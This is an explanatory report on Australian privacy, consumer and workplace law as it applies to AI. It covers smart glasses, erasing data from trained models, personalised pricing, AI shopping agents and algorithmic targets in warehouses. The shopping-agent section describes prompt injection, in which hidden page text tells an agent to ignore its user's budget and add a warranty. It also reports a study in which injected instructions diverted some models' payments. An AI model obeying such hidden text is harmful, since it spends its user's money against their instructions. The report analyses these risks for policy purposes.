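A woman wears camera glasses in a café and asks the built-in assistant to read the menu. The camera also records the couple at the next table.

The Privacy Act does not apply to the wearer, because she is acting in a personal capacity, and the draft would not change that. Sparke Helmore likewise says the Act covers smart-glasses data only when an organisation it regulates collects it. The couple's only claim against the wearer under the Act is the 2024 right to sue. An accidental recording in a café would almost certainly not be serious enough to qualify, though a secret recording in a changing room very likely would be.

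The legal position of the company that makes the glasses depends on where the recording goes. If the glasses process the recording and discard it without sending it anywhere, the company might not be collecting anything. If they upload it to the company's servers and the company keeps it, the couple's faces and conversation are personal information under both the present Act and the draft. The company needs consent to turn the faces into biometric templates, and strangers in a café have not given it.

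The draft would add the fair and reasonable test to whatever the company does with ordinary footage. The company could easily defend reading a menu and deleting the video at once, but it would be much harder to defend keeping the video to train a vision model, because the couple did not expect that, received no notice and had no choice. Under present law, the company would argue that it reasonably needs the footage and that its methods are fair, and it might well lose too. The outcome may therefore not change much, but the reasons for it would be clearer.

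The department seems unsure that this is enough. It asked whether the new definitions deal with wearable devices and how consent can be meaningful when people do not know a camera is on. It also mentioned further measures on wearables and connected cars, but published no draft text for them.

### Can a company erase someone from a trained model?

The draft would give people a right to have a "large digital platform" destroy the personal information it holds about them. The term covers platforms that provide a social media, messaging or other listed online service and meet either of two size thresholds. Either the platform's corporate group earned at least A$500 million worldwide in the previous financial year, or the service averaged at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. The largest chatbot companies would easily meet the revenue threshold. The government could add smaller platforms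 by regulation.

The user average counts only the whole months in which the service operated. If an AI app launched on 1 March and had one, two, three and four million Australian users in the four months to June, its average would be 2.5 million and the right would apply from July. Averaged over twelve months, the same figures would give about 830,000, so the method applies the right to fast-growing AI products sooner. The right also covers people who aren't customers, so someone who has never used a chatbot could ask its provider to destroy the data it holds about them.

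A company can usually find and delete chat logs, saved "memories", advertising labels and stored copies of training data, because these are ordinary records. A trained model, however, has no separate entry for each person to find and delete. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the model predicts text better, and one person's post slightly affects many of the same numbers as millions of other posts. Yet models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that appeared many times.

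The draft does not mention trained models. The right covers only information that a platform "holds", so a company could argue that its model contains patterns, not personal information. European regulators have disagreed about this. Hamburg's data protection authority took that view in July 2024, but the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model. It is hard to argue that a model contains no personal information if a few prompts reliably produce a private person's address.

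The company would next argue that it cannot comply. The draft excuses a platform if, after it has taken reasonable steps, destruction is still unreasonable or impracticable because of "technical impossibility or infeasibility". The surest way to remove someone's data is to retrain the model without it, which can cost many millions of dollars. A company that received 500 requests a month could not do that each time. "Unlearning" methods, which adjust an existing model to suppress particular information, are cheaper, but the information can sometimes be recovered. A filter can stop the chatbot from showing an answer, but it does not destroy the underlying data.

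The exception would therefore probably protect most existing models. But it applies only to the extent that destruction is infeasible, so the company would still have to delete the person's chat logs and its stored copies of their posts, which would also keep those copies out of its next model. The company would have to explain in writing what it had kept and why, and the department puts the burden of proving an exception on the platform.

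When discussing a similar exception to people's right to see their data, the department warned that a company would be unlikely to have taken reasonable steps if it deliberately designed its systems to make access impossible. The same reasoning should apply to erasure, where it would count against a developer that deliberately discarded its records of what went into a model, but not against one that used the standard training method.

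When a company cannot give people access to their data in the usual way, the Act requires it to take reasonable steps to find another way that meets their needs. The erasure clause has no equivalent. The government could close this gap by requiring a company that cannot remove someone's data from a model to filter the model's answers and leave the data out of the next version. Without such a clause, a person would have to argue that each answer revealing their details is a new disclosure and fails the fair and reasonable test. That is a decent argument, but few people would have the time to pursue it.

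### Objections from both directions

The department took submissions for less than three weeks and encouraged people to keep them to around 1,000 words, or about 25 words for each of the roughly 40 proposals. Many of the early published reactions came from law firms, whose clients would have to comply with the changes.

Gilbert + Tobin's *One giant leap* calls the draft a "decisive shift" that would force organisations to overhaul their practices. Rountree, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A new era for privacy*, question whether the government considered productivity. They also point out that the children's privacy code, due on 10 December 2026, would need redrafting if the bill passed. Companies could therefore have to adapt to the new code and then to its redrafted version.

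The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against an erasure right in August 2025, before the draft appeared. It said that compliance would be expensive and the benefits to individuals were uncertain. The draft partly meets this objection by limiting the right to large platforms, which can best afford to comply.

The government answers concerns about cost by saying that one test would replace several complicated rules, and that processors and researchers would have fewer duties. The text does both, but small companies may find the test harder to follow than specific rules, and may have the same difficulty with the duty of care. The department says the regulator will publish guidance with practical examples.

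The privacy regulator had argued for a fairness test during the earlier review of the Act. The main argument for one is that people cannot study the data practices of every service they use, so relying on their consent places too great a burden on them. Rowland cited a finding that almost four in five Australians feel they have little or no control over their information. That supports the case for change, but it measures how people feel and doesn't show that this test would give them more control. *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, from the IAPP, a professional body for people who work in privacy, describes the package as a shift towards greater accountability and stronger individual rights.

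People who want stronger protection could still object to the exemption for small businesses, which the text keeps. A companion app with a turnover of A$2 million could remain outside the Act while holding thousands of intimate conversations, unless it counts as a health service or trades in data. They could also object that the text lets companies collect sensitive facts from public posts without asking. The department replies that such collection must still be fair and reasonable. How much that protects people will depend on the regulator, which would have to bring cases against some of the world's richest companies under a standard no Australian court has yet applied to AI training.

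## Does consumer law cover personalised prices and AI agents that shop?

The Australian Consumer Law lets a business charge two people different prices for the same thing, and it has no specific rule on using personal data to set those prices. It gives people more protection when an AI agent makes a bad purchase, mainly because a business is liable for misleading customers whatever technology it uses. A new ban on unfair trading practices, which starts on 1 July 2027, may cover the worst cases of personalised pricing and of bad purchases by AI agents.

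### What the government has done since July

Treasury appears to have published no consultation paper or draft law on surveillance pricing or agentic commerce by 6 December 2026, so the promise to examine options appears unfulfilled. Consumer ministers heard about both as "emerging risks" at their July meeting in Darwin, according to Inside State Government's *Consumer Affairs Ministers reaffirm commitment to new e-bike safety standards development*. They asked for an e-bike safety standard and made product safety law their next urgent priority, but apparently made no decisions about AI.

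In *Transcript*, a radio interview on 30 September, Leigh (2026) said the government was "now looking at" whether AI shoppers might harm consumers. On 21 November, *Know Your Consumer Rights This Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (Leigh, 2026) listed six government consumer protections, none specific to AI.

Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the law's general principles were well suited to AI products and that the consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), did not need new powers to deal with AI. It did suggest smaller changes, including clearer definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer". The law gives buyers of goods different rights from buyers of services, and it is often hard to tell which an AI product is. The review also questioned a defence that protects manufacturers if a product was safe when sold, because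 a manufacturer can later make a product such as a smart fridge unsafe with a software update.

Treasury consulted on the review in October and November 2024, before AI agents that pay for things were widely available. It mentioned personalised pricing only briefly, as a practice that could lead to more misleading conduct. When the review came out, the government promised to keep checking the law as agentic AI developed (Treasury, 2025).

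### How a seller works out what a person will pay

To set a personal price, a seller needs to estimate the most a customer would pay, which the law firm Gadens calls "inferred willingness to pay". The seller starts with records of who bought and who left without buying at various prices, ideally prices that it varied at random. It then fits a model that uses details such as a customer's location, device and past purchases to estimate how likely that customer is to buy at each price.

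The last step is to choose the price with the highest expected profit. Suppose a heater costs the seller A$40, and the model estimates that a visitor has a 60% chance of buying it at A$120 and a 45% chance at A$150. The expected profit is A$48 at the lower price and A$49.50 at the higher one, so the visitor sees A$150.

The table shows what happens with four invented buyers. For simplicity, the seller estimates everyone's limit correctly and charges 10% less than that.

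| | Most the buyer would pay | One price for all | Personal price | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | A$200 | A$120 | A$180 | Pays A$60 more |
| Ben | A$150 | A$120 | A$135 | Pays A$15 more |
| Chloe | A$120 | A$120 | A$108 | Pays A$12 less |
| Dan | A$80 | Does not buy | A$72 | Gets a heater for A$8 less than his limit |
| Seller's profit | | A$240 | A$335 | |

The most profitable single price is A$120. With personal prices the seller earns A$95 more, and the buyers as a group are A$55 worse off. But Chloe and Dan gain, and Dan would otherwise have no heater. Asha may be paying more because her heating failed on the coldest night of the year, rather than because she is rich.

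In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra report an experiment that randomly varied the prices the US recruitment site ZipRecruiter offered to new business customers. They estimated that, compared with the best single price, personalised prices would raise profit by 19% and leave customers as a whole worse off, although more than 60% of them would pay less.

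Dynamic pricing differs from surveillance pricing because the price changes with demand or the time of day, and everyone sees the same price at the same moment. An airline that raises all its fares before Christmas is pricing dynamically. A loyalty discount isn't surveillance pricing either if every member gets it on published terms. It becomes surveillance pricing when a supermarket studies each member's purchases and gives the best discounts to those it thinks might leave. Members it expects to stay then pay more than the others, even though the supermarket hasn't raised their prices.

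### How common is it?

Nobody has good figures on how common personalised pricing is in Australia. The consumer group CHOICE is still asking the public for tip-offs about companies that might be doing it, in *Have your say on surveillance pricing*. The group's best-known evidence is from 2020, when it asked 60 volunteers to look up the price of a premium Tinder subscription. The monthly price ranged from A$6.99 to A$34.37, and people over 30 were generally quoted higher prices. This evidence covers only one app and a small group of volunteers.

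The largest careful test is probably a European Commission study from 2018. Mystery shoppers visited 160 websites in eight countries and compared the prices they saw with and without revealing information about themselves. Prices for identical products differed in about 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was under 1.6%. Changing the order of products was much more common, and 61% of the sites did it. A seller can get more money from a customer by showing expensive heaters first, without changing any price.

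The study is old, and pricing software has improved since. In 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, two US advocacy groups, had 437 volunteers check grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price at the same shop at the same time, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said these were random tests that used no personal data, and stopped them soon afterwards. The two groups did not show that personal data was used. Random tests produce the data a seller would need to start surveillance pricing, though they are not surveillance pricing themselves.

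The evidence shows that sellers can personalise prices and that a few have, but not that the practice is widespread. Widespread use would be hard to detect because each shopper sees only the price offered to them.

### Which existing rules apply to a personal price?

The ban on misleading conduct applies if the seller creates a false impression. If Asha's screen reads "our lowest price" while Dan's shows A$72, the seller has probably broken the law, even if no one meant to deceive her. If the screen shows only "A$180", her case is much weaker. Silence can mislead where a customer could reasonably expect to be told something, but Treasury points out that a business does not have to volunteer every fact a customer would find useful. Asha could argue that people expect a shop to charge everyone the same price, and a court might agree. That argument will weaken as people get used to personal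 prices.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Dark patterns to face the light of day* explains that the government left a specific ban on dynamic pricing out of its draft unfair trading bill because the rules on misleading conduct already covered it. Those rules cover deception about a price, but they don't cover a seller charging more because it knows the buyer is desperate.

The law on unfair contract terms helps even less here. A court can strike out a one-sided term in a standard contract, but the law exempts the upfront price if the seller discloses it clearly. Asha cannot use these rules to challenge the A$180 price as too high. They might help a subscriber whose contract lets the company raise the fee at any time based on what it learns about them.

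Discrimination law prohibits sellers from charging people more because of attributes such as race, sex or age, with exceptions for genuine concessions such as seniors' discounts. A dating app that charges people more for being over 30 may therefore be breaking the law. An algorithm that doesn't use customers' race but charges more in certain suburbs might also discriminate indirectly, if it disadvantages one group and the practice is unreasonable. But sellers most want to know how urgently a customer needs something, what they earn and whether they own an expensive phone, none of which is a protected attribute.

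The new ban on unfair trading practices is the most promising of the existing rules. Parliament passed it on 2 July 2026, according to Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime* (Thompson, Hick and colleagues, 2026) explains that a business breaks the ban if its conduct manipulates the consumer or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer decides, and if that conduct also causes detriment or is likely to. Detriment can be as small as wasted time. The draft that Gilbert + Tobin described covered only *unreasonable* manipulation, but the final text dropped that word.

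The Act lists failing to disclose material information as an example of what may break the rule. If the seller inferred from Asha's searches that her heating had failed, hid that it had used this to set the price, and added a countdown timer, she would have a good argument. Her argument would be weaker without the timer. The government's explanatory memorandum indicates that the ban is not meant to catch generally accepted sales practices, and sellers will argue that charging what a customer will pay is a long-established one.

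In a June speech, Treasury's *Competition policy for invisible agents* (2026), Leigh listed hidden steering and "personalised pressure" as AI practices the ban might address, but not personalised prices. Parliament had not yet passed the ban. According to Mallesons, the ban also leaves out financial services, although the government has consulted on including them. Lenders and insurers have more reason than most businesses to set a different price for each customer.

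Discrimination law already prevents some surveillance pricing, so CHOICE slightly exaggerates when it tells the public that "there are currently no laws to prevent" it. The statement is nearly true for a seller that does not base prices on protected attributes and makes no false claims.

### The regulator's cases

The ACCC's main success in a case about an algorithm was against Trivago, a hotel comparison site. Trivago advertised that it helped people find the best price for a room. Its algorithm also took account of how much each booking site paid Trivago per click, and in about two-thirds of listings the offer it highlighted was not the cheapest. The Federal Court found in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and in April 2022 it ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million.

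The ACCC won its case against Trivago without a law about algorithms, but it needed Trivago's internal data and expert evidence about how the ranking worked, and the case took almost four years from start to penalty. A shopping agent that takes commissions while promising to find its user the best deal would be doing much the same thing as Trivago, except that it might show one product instead of a list.

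In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft over how it sold its AI assistant, Copilot, not over anything the assistant did. It alleged that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million Australian subscribers when it added Copilot to their software and raised the price without telling them they could keep a cheaper plan without it. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds the next month, but this did not by itself end the case.

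A company's maximum penalty for such conduct has since risen to the greatest of A$100 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 30% of its turnover, as Thompson and colleagues report. The Act that raised it received assent on 27 March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Treasury Laws Amendment (Doubling Penalties for ACCC Enforcement) Bill 2026*, 2026).

### An AI agent buys the wrong shoes

Mei, another invented customer, pays A$10 a month for an AI shopping agent. She asks it to buy waterproof running shoes for less than A$150 and lets it use her card. It spends A$140 on a pair that is not waterproof.

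Mei is probably bound by the purchase. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to the contract or owe anyone money, and the contract is between Mei and the shop. Under Australia's electronic transactions laws, a contract made by automated systems is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The same laws let a person withdraw some typing errors, but that rule is for a human who presses the wrong key and doesn't obviously help when software makes a poor choice. If the agent had spent A$400, Mei could argue that she never authorised it, and the shop would reply that it could not have known her limit. No Australian court seems to have settled that argument for an AI agent.

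If the shop's listing described the shoes as waterproof, they do not match their description. That is likely to be a major failure, which would let Mei choose between a refund and a replacement. If the listing was accurate and the agent misread it, the shop owes her nothing. Australian law gives buyers no general right to return goods they don't want, although many shops accept such returns.

She would then have to turn to the company that supplies the agent. A business must provide services with due care and skill, and the services must be fit for any purpose the customer has made known. Mei stated hers plainly. If the failure is major, she can cancel the subscription and claim a refund, and she can also seek compensation for her loss, which is A$140 less whatever the shoes are worth to her. Treasury explains that for the basic remedies she only has to show that something went wrong, not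 why. To get compensation through a court or tribunal, she also has to prove that the fault caused her loss. It is less clear how far these guarantees apply to an agent that is free to use.

Some people told Treasury that the usual remedy for a minor failure in a service, which is to supply it again, makes little sense if the fault is in the algorithm. They have a point, because the same agent may repeat its mistake. Treasury also considered a European proposal under which courts would sometimes presume that a faulty AI system had caused the damage. It found too little evidence that Australia needed this, and the European Commission has since dropped the proposal.

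The responsibility shifts if the shoes are waterproof but the agent chose them because the shop pays the agent's supplier a commission. If the supplier promised to find "the best shoes for you" and did not mention the commission, it has probably misled Mei. The goods are fine, so she has no claim against the shop unless it took part in the deception. Her loss may be only the A$30 she could have saved on a similar pair. Almost nobody would go to a tribunal over that, but the same loss across 500,000 customers would total A$15 million, so this sort of case needs a regulator.

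Manipulation through the shop's own page is harder to fit into the law. A shop can hide text on its page that people can't see but software can read, instructing any visiting agent to ignore its user's budget and add an A$60 warranty. This is called prompt injection. Mei never visited the page herself, so the shop could argue that it deceived a machine and not a consumer. A court would probably be unsympathetic, since the shop set out to take her money, and a false statement to her agent can still be a false statement made in selling to her. The new ban raises a similar difficulty because it refers to manipulating "the consumer" and to the environment in which the consumer decides, but Mei had left the decision to the agent. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that manipulating someone's software counts as manipulating them.

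The agent's supplier may be liable as well. Prompt injection is a well-known weakness, and a supplier that did little to guard against it would struggle to show that it took due care.

Sometimes the shop provides the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had misinformed them about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Leigh wants the same principle to apply to AI agents. Under Australian law, a shop would be liable to a customer its chatbot misinformed in this way. Treasury adds that a small business could then seek a remedy from the company that sold it the chatbot, if the product was not fit for its purpose.

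### How shopping agents choose

Experiments suggest that these failures are realistic. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had agents based on several leading models buy products in a mock online shop, and randomly varied each product's price, rating, labels and position on the page. The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, but position also affected what they bought, and different models favoured different positions. The agents tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to choose those that the platform endorsed. Small changes to a product's description could win it a much larger share of sales.

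The aversion to sponsored products may help consumers, but it also gives sellers and platforms a strong reason to disguise paid placements.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with AI agents acting for both buyers and sellers. The buyers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times more from answering quickly than from offering better quality. Prompt injection diverted all of some models' payments to malicious sellers, while at least one model resisted every attack. The models in both experiments are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well choose better, but customers still have no easy way to tell whether the model shopping for them has these weaknesses.

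### The options for lawmakers

*Disclosure* is the mildest option and the most widely adopted. Since May 2022, European Union law has required online traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Since November 2025, New York has gone a little further by requiring sellers to display a set sentence stating that an algorithm used the customer's personal data to set the price. Disclosure costs little and still allows discounts. But Asha and Dan would see the same sentence, and neither would learn who was paying more. Sellers would have to show the standard price beside the personal one for the notice to be of much use. Leigh argued in June that a common price gives people a benchmark.

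CHOICE is asking the public whether the government should ban the practice. China already prohibits unreasonable price differences that result from automated decisions, and in the United States, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, backed a ban for groceries in 2026. CHOICE's *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI* argues that AI could make it much harder for people to judge value or shop around, and so push prices up. A ban would protect Asha from paying A$180, but it would also leave Dan without the heater, and lawmakers would have to decide what to do about student discounts and loyalty schemes. A compromise that banned personal increases but allowed personal discounts would achieve very little on its own, because the seller could publish a price of A$180 and give Ben, Chloe and Dan discounts that kept every price in the table the same.

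An *opt-out* lets people refuse to have their data used. China's law requires something like this for automated marketing. An opt-out respects people's choices, but it can backfire unless the law also controls the price people get after opting out. If Asha and Ben both opted out and the seller could set a separate price for such customers, its most profitable price would be A$150. Ben would do better to opt back in and pay A$135, leaving Asha as the only one opted out, with a price of up to A$200. The draft privacy bill might do more for her by requiring consent before a company infers sensitive facts, although a broken heater is not one.

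The main proposal for agents is a *duty of loyalty*. Leigh suggested in June that companies whose agents claim to act for a user should disclose payments and commissions in a form that both people and machines can read. He compared this to the rules for financial advisers, who in Australia must also act in their clients' best interests. A full duty of loyalty would go further than disclosure, because an agent's supplier could not meet it just by disclosing a commission in small print. No major jurisdiction appears to have adopted such a duty specifically for shopping agents.

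The case for a best-interests duty is that people hand over the whole decision, so they have little chance to notice bad advice. But commissions fund free agents, and users who can't afford a subscription might lose access to them. Someone's best interests are also hard to define when they want shoes that are cheap, durable and delivered by Friday. Leigh himself warned that complex rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. A narrower duty would stop agents from letting a payment affect a recommendation unless the user has agreed. This would avoid most of these problems and be easier to test.

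All these rules depend on whether someone can check what sellers and agents do. In the June speech, Leigh proposed that regulators use fleets of artificial shoppers that ask for the same product at the same moment but appear to differ in income or urgency. He suggested that the AI Safety Institute could help the ACCC with this. He also wanted companies to keep records of the instructions and data behind each pricing system. Test purchases can show that one shopper pays more than another, but the ACCC would need the seller's records to find out why.

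## What would AI safety at work mean in law?

In law, AI safety at work currently means the duties Australian employers already have to keep people safe, consult them, and treat them fairly before dismissing them. These duties apply whether a supervisor or software sets the pace of work, and the July release added nothing to them. New South Wales has gone further by passing a law on algorithms at work, but its main duties do not appear to have started by 6 December 2026.

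### The forum and its five themes

The release named the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, which the government elsewhere calls the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum. Rishworth chaired its first meeting in Adelaide on 29 April 2026. According to HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*, it meets at least three times a year. Its members include the secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union body, and the chief executives of the Business Council of Australia, the Australian Industry Group and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Patrick Kidd, who runs a training body called the Future Skills Organisation, is also a member.

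The five agreed priority areas, which the release does not list, are almost certainly the "themes" that the minister, Rishworth, named in the speech *Future Skills Organisation AI Forum*: trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity. The forum discussed trust first and is writing best-practice guidance on how to introduce AI at work. It appears to have published no guidance by 6 December, and nobody has publicly explained what the "safety" theme covers.

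The Australian Government Directory's *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum* page classes the forum as a non-statutory advisory body. It cannot make rules, inspect workplaces or issue fines. Even if every member agreed on a new safety duty, governments, mostly state ones, would still have to legislate for it. The forum also cannot stop an employer from installing a system during the talks. The day before the first meeting, Rishworth said talks of this kind "should not involve a right of veto", according to MLex's *Australian government announces AI workplace regulation talks* (2026).

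The forum may be most useful in contributing to a study that Rishworth's department is doing on whether workplace laws suit AI. The study's topics include accountability, consultation, surveillance and work intensification, according to *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2026), a set of papers that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law. The department blacked out or deleted most of the pages, so its views on these topics are unknown. In April it planned to consult the forum and then publish the study, but it does not seem to have done so yet.

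### The duties that already apply

Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted the model work health and safety law, and Victoria's own law has similar duties. A business must, so far as is reasonably practicable, remove risks to health, including psychological health, and reduce those it cannot remove. The draft digital duty of care used a similar test. The work safety duty protects contractors and labour-hire workers as well as employees, and a business can breach it before anyone gets hurt.

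The business must also consult workers about risks and about changes that may affect their health or safety. Workers can elect health and safety representatives. A trained representative can issue a notice requiring the business to fix a breach, and can direct people to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk.

The Fair Work Act, the federal law on employment conditions, covers most private sector employees. It deals with consultation on major change, redundancy, discrimination and unfair dismissal. Since February 2025 it has also let many gig workers challenge a platform that unfairly cuts off their account. This protection is one of the few federal work rules written with automated management in mind.

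In its March reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) wrote that using AI "does not change employers' legal duties" under either body of law, and that employers cannot shift their liability to an AI system. That is surely correct, but it leaves open how duties written for human managers apply when no manager made the decision.

### A warehouse that raises its own targets

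Suppose a grocery warehouse employs 400 pickers, who collect items for delivery. New software sets a target of 120 items an hour and raises it by 1% after every week in which most pickers meet it. If most meet it every week, the target reaches 155 after six months, although no manager chose that number. Strain injuries rise from ten in the six months before the software was introduced to 18 in the six months after.

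The injury count is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance would produce a rise at least that large about one time in eleven even if the risk had not changed. But the **safety duty** concerns risk, so the company cannot wait for better proof. It knows that people now lift about 30% more often each hour and that more of them are reporting strains. It also ought to know that a target that moves whenever people reach it leaves them with little control over their work, which is a recognised psychological hazard.

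The obvious remedy is to cap the target at 135. Compared with 155, that would reduce the company's hourly output by up to 13%, unless it paid for extra pickers to make up the difference. A court would consider the cost, but the company would have to show that it was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The company might do better to argue that lifting aids, job rotation and longer breaks would make 155 safe, though a poster about lifting technique would not be enough.

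The company should have consulted on safety before it switched the software on. The law probably does not require a meeting about every 1% rise, which would be absurd. It makes more sense to consult on the formula, including what raises the target, whether anything lowers it, and where it stops rising. If the company cannot explain the formula because the supplier keeps it secret, it will struggle to show that it consulted properly.

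The supplier may owe a duty too. Designers, manufacturers and suppliers of equipment for work must make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and in its reply the government interprets this as including software. It also says that Safe Work Australia is examining these duties to make sure they cover software, so the government is evidently not certain of its interpretation.

**Consultation under workplace relations law** is easier to avoid. Awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry, typically require an employer to consult once it has made a definite decision to introduce a major change likely to have significant effects on employees. Installing the software probably qualifies if it changes people's jobs. The later rise from 120 to 155 may not qualify, because it came in 26 small steps that nobody decided on. This seems to be a gap in the duty to consult, since the harm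 in the example comes from those steps.

Suppose the company dismisses Joan, a picker with four years' service, for averaging 140. She can bring an **unfair dismissal** claim to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. It would consider whether the company had a valid reason, warned her and gave her a chance to respond. Joan can point out that 140 was well above the target six months earlier. The company would have a poor case if its manager could say only that the computer flagged her. If she won, she could get her job back or up to 26 weeks' pay.

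Many of Joan's colleagues could not use this route. An employee needs at least six months' service, or twelve in a small business, and a casual worker generally needs to have worked regular shifts. A labour-hire picker can claim only against the agency, which may have had no say in the target. The claim also does not help people who meet the target of 155 and hurt their backs.

If Joan had complained about safety before she lost her job, she could also allege that the company punished her for it. The company would then have to prove that the complaint was not a reason for its decision. Employers usually do this by calling the manager who made the decision as a witness, but software cannot testify, so the company would need records showing which data the system used.

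The example resembles a real dispute. In late 2024 more than 1,500 workers at Woolworths distribution centres went on strike for 17 days, partly over a system that measured how fast they picked against a standard time. They won limits on the company's use of the measurements to discipline people. They won these limits by bargaining, without a safety prosecution or a new law.

### How good is the evidence of harm?

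Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, often called algorithmic management, is common. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, as did 79% on average in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey did not cover Australia, and it counted ordinary programs such as rostering software.

The evidence linking workplace monitoring to stress is reasonably good, but the average effect is small. Siegel and colleagues pooled 70 samples in 2022 and found that monitored workers were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied. The correlations were about 0.1, which means monitoring accounted for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. Monitoring had practically no relationship with performance. A 2023 analysis by Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples covering 23,461 people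 and also found more stress and no gain in performance. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

These averages combine mild and harsh monitoring, so they are a poor guide to warehouses where workers can lose their jobs for missing a target. Evidence on injuries in such warehouses comes mostly from Amazon in the United States. Gutelius and Pinto, of the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 2023. They found that 41% said they had been injured while working at Amazon, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The researchers recruited people online, so workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group.

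The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, used injury records that companies must file with the government to calculate that Amazon had 6.8 serious injuries per 100 warehouse workers in 2021, compared with 3.3 at other warehouses. That comparison is better, but Amazon's warehouses differ from others in more than their targets. For example, they differ in how many robots they use. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's internal studies had linked speed to injury. Amazon disputed the report and called one of those studies flawed.

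No study seems to isolate the effect of automatic target-setting on injury rates, in Australia or elsewhere. The available evidence is still enough to treat a steadily rising target as a hazard, and safety law requires a business to act once there is a hazard.

### New South Wales makes algorithms a safety matter

New South Wales passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act on 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The main duties in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the version that left the lower house, were these:

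- A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.
- It must ensure the same for the *allocation of work* by such a system.
- When it uses a system to allocate work, it must consider whether this leads to excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or to unlawful discrimination.

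The Law Society Journal's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* describes this as a shift from treating such systems as neutral business tools to treating them as a regulated risk. The practical change is smaller than this suggests, because the general safety duty already covered them. In the warehouse example, the company would have owed its pickers much the same protection without the Act. But the company can no longer argue that a target is purely a commercial matter, because the law now explicitly requires it to consider unreasonable metrics.

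The more contentious part concerns union officials who hold a permit to enter workplaces and investigate suspected safety breaches. They could already inspect a digital system, but the Act also lets them require the business to give them "reasonable assistance", which they need if the system is locked. Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* reports that parliament accepted important opposition changes before the final vote. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, the state regulator's guide to the law, describes several safeguards that were missing from the lower house's text. An official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, the regulator must consult the public on guidelines for the power, and the minister must review the law after a year.

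The guidelines also delay the main duties, which cannot start until at least a month after the guidelines' publication. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out three stages of consultation, which the regulator was still working through in mid-2026. The delay is odd for the safety duties, which are unrelated to union entry.

Employers object that the definition is too broad. A spreadsheet that sorts the roster by surname is, strictly, an algorithm. Writing for the employer group Business NSW, Greenwood (2026) argues in *New Digital Work Systems Laws* that key terms need defining. The breadth matters little for the first two duties, because a spreadsheet that endangers nobody breaches neither. The complaint is stronger against "excessive or unreasonable", because the bill gives no measure of either and two inspectors could disagree about the same target.

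### Victoria's plan lost its sponsor

The Fair Work Act leaves workplace surveillance largely to the states and territories. A 2005 New South Wales statute generally requires employers to give 14 days' notice before they start monitoring, and the Australian Capital Territory has a similar law. Victoria has only a general law on surveillance devices.

The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into workplace surveillance* found that technology and remote work had increased monitoring, and that employers increasingly use AI for it. The committee accepted that employers can have legitimate reasons to monitor staff. According to the Victorian Government's (2025) summary, it also found that excessive or secretive surveillance may harm morale and commitment, and that the state needs new laws that do not depend on any one technology. In November 2025 the government supported 15 of the 18 recommendations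 in principle, according to the law firm HFW.

In July 2026 Victoria's Labor government announced a plan that went well beyond New South Wales's approach. A union account, OHS Reps' *Federal and Victorian governments announce laws against intrusive workplace surveillance*, describes the main points. Employers would have to tell workers about monitoring and consult them before introducing it. They could watch people covertly only if they suspected unlawful activity. A human would have to review any significant automated decision based on surveillance data, and workers could see the data behind decisions about them. The plan would generally ban systems that analyse workers' emotions, except for safety uses such as detecting fatigue in truck drivers.

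Under such a law, Joan could have seen her own pick rates and had a person review her dismissal. The review would have helped her little if the manager approved whatever the software recommended, so its value would have depended largely on how the bill defined a review.

The plan never became a bill, and Australian Business Lawyers & Advisors' *AI and workplace surveillance* described it as an election commitment without even an exposure draft. Labor then lost the Victorian election of 28 November in a landslide, as The Straits Times' *Australia’s conservatives win landslide victory in bellwether Victoria state* (2026) reported. The incoming Liberal premier, Jess Wilson, doesn't have to keep the defeated government's promise, so the plan probably won't go ahead in this form.

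### The federal reply to the Future of Work inquiry

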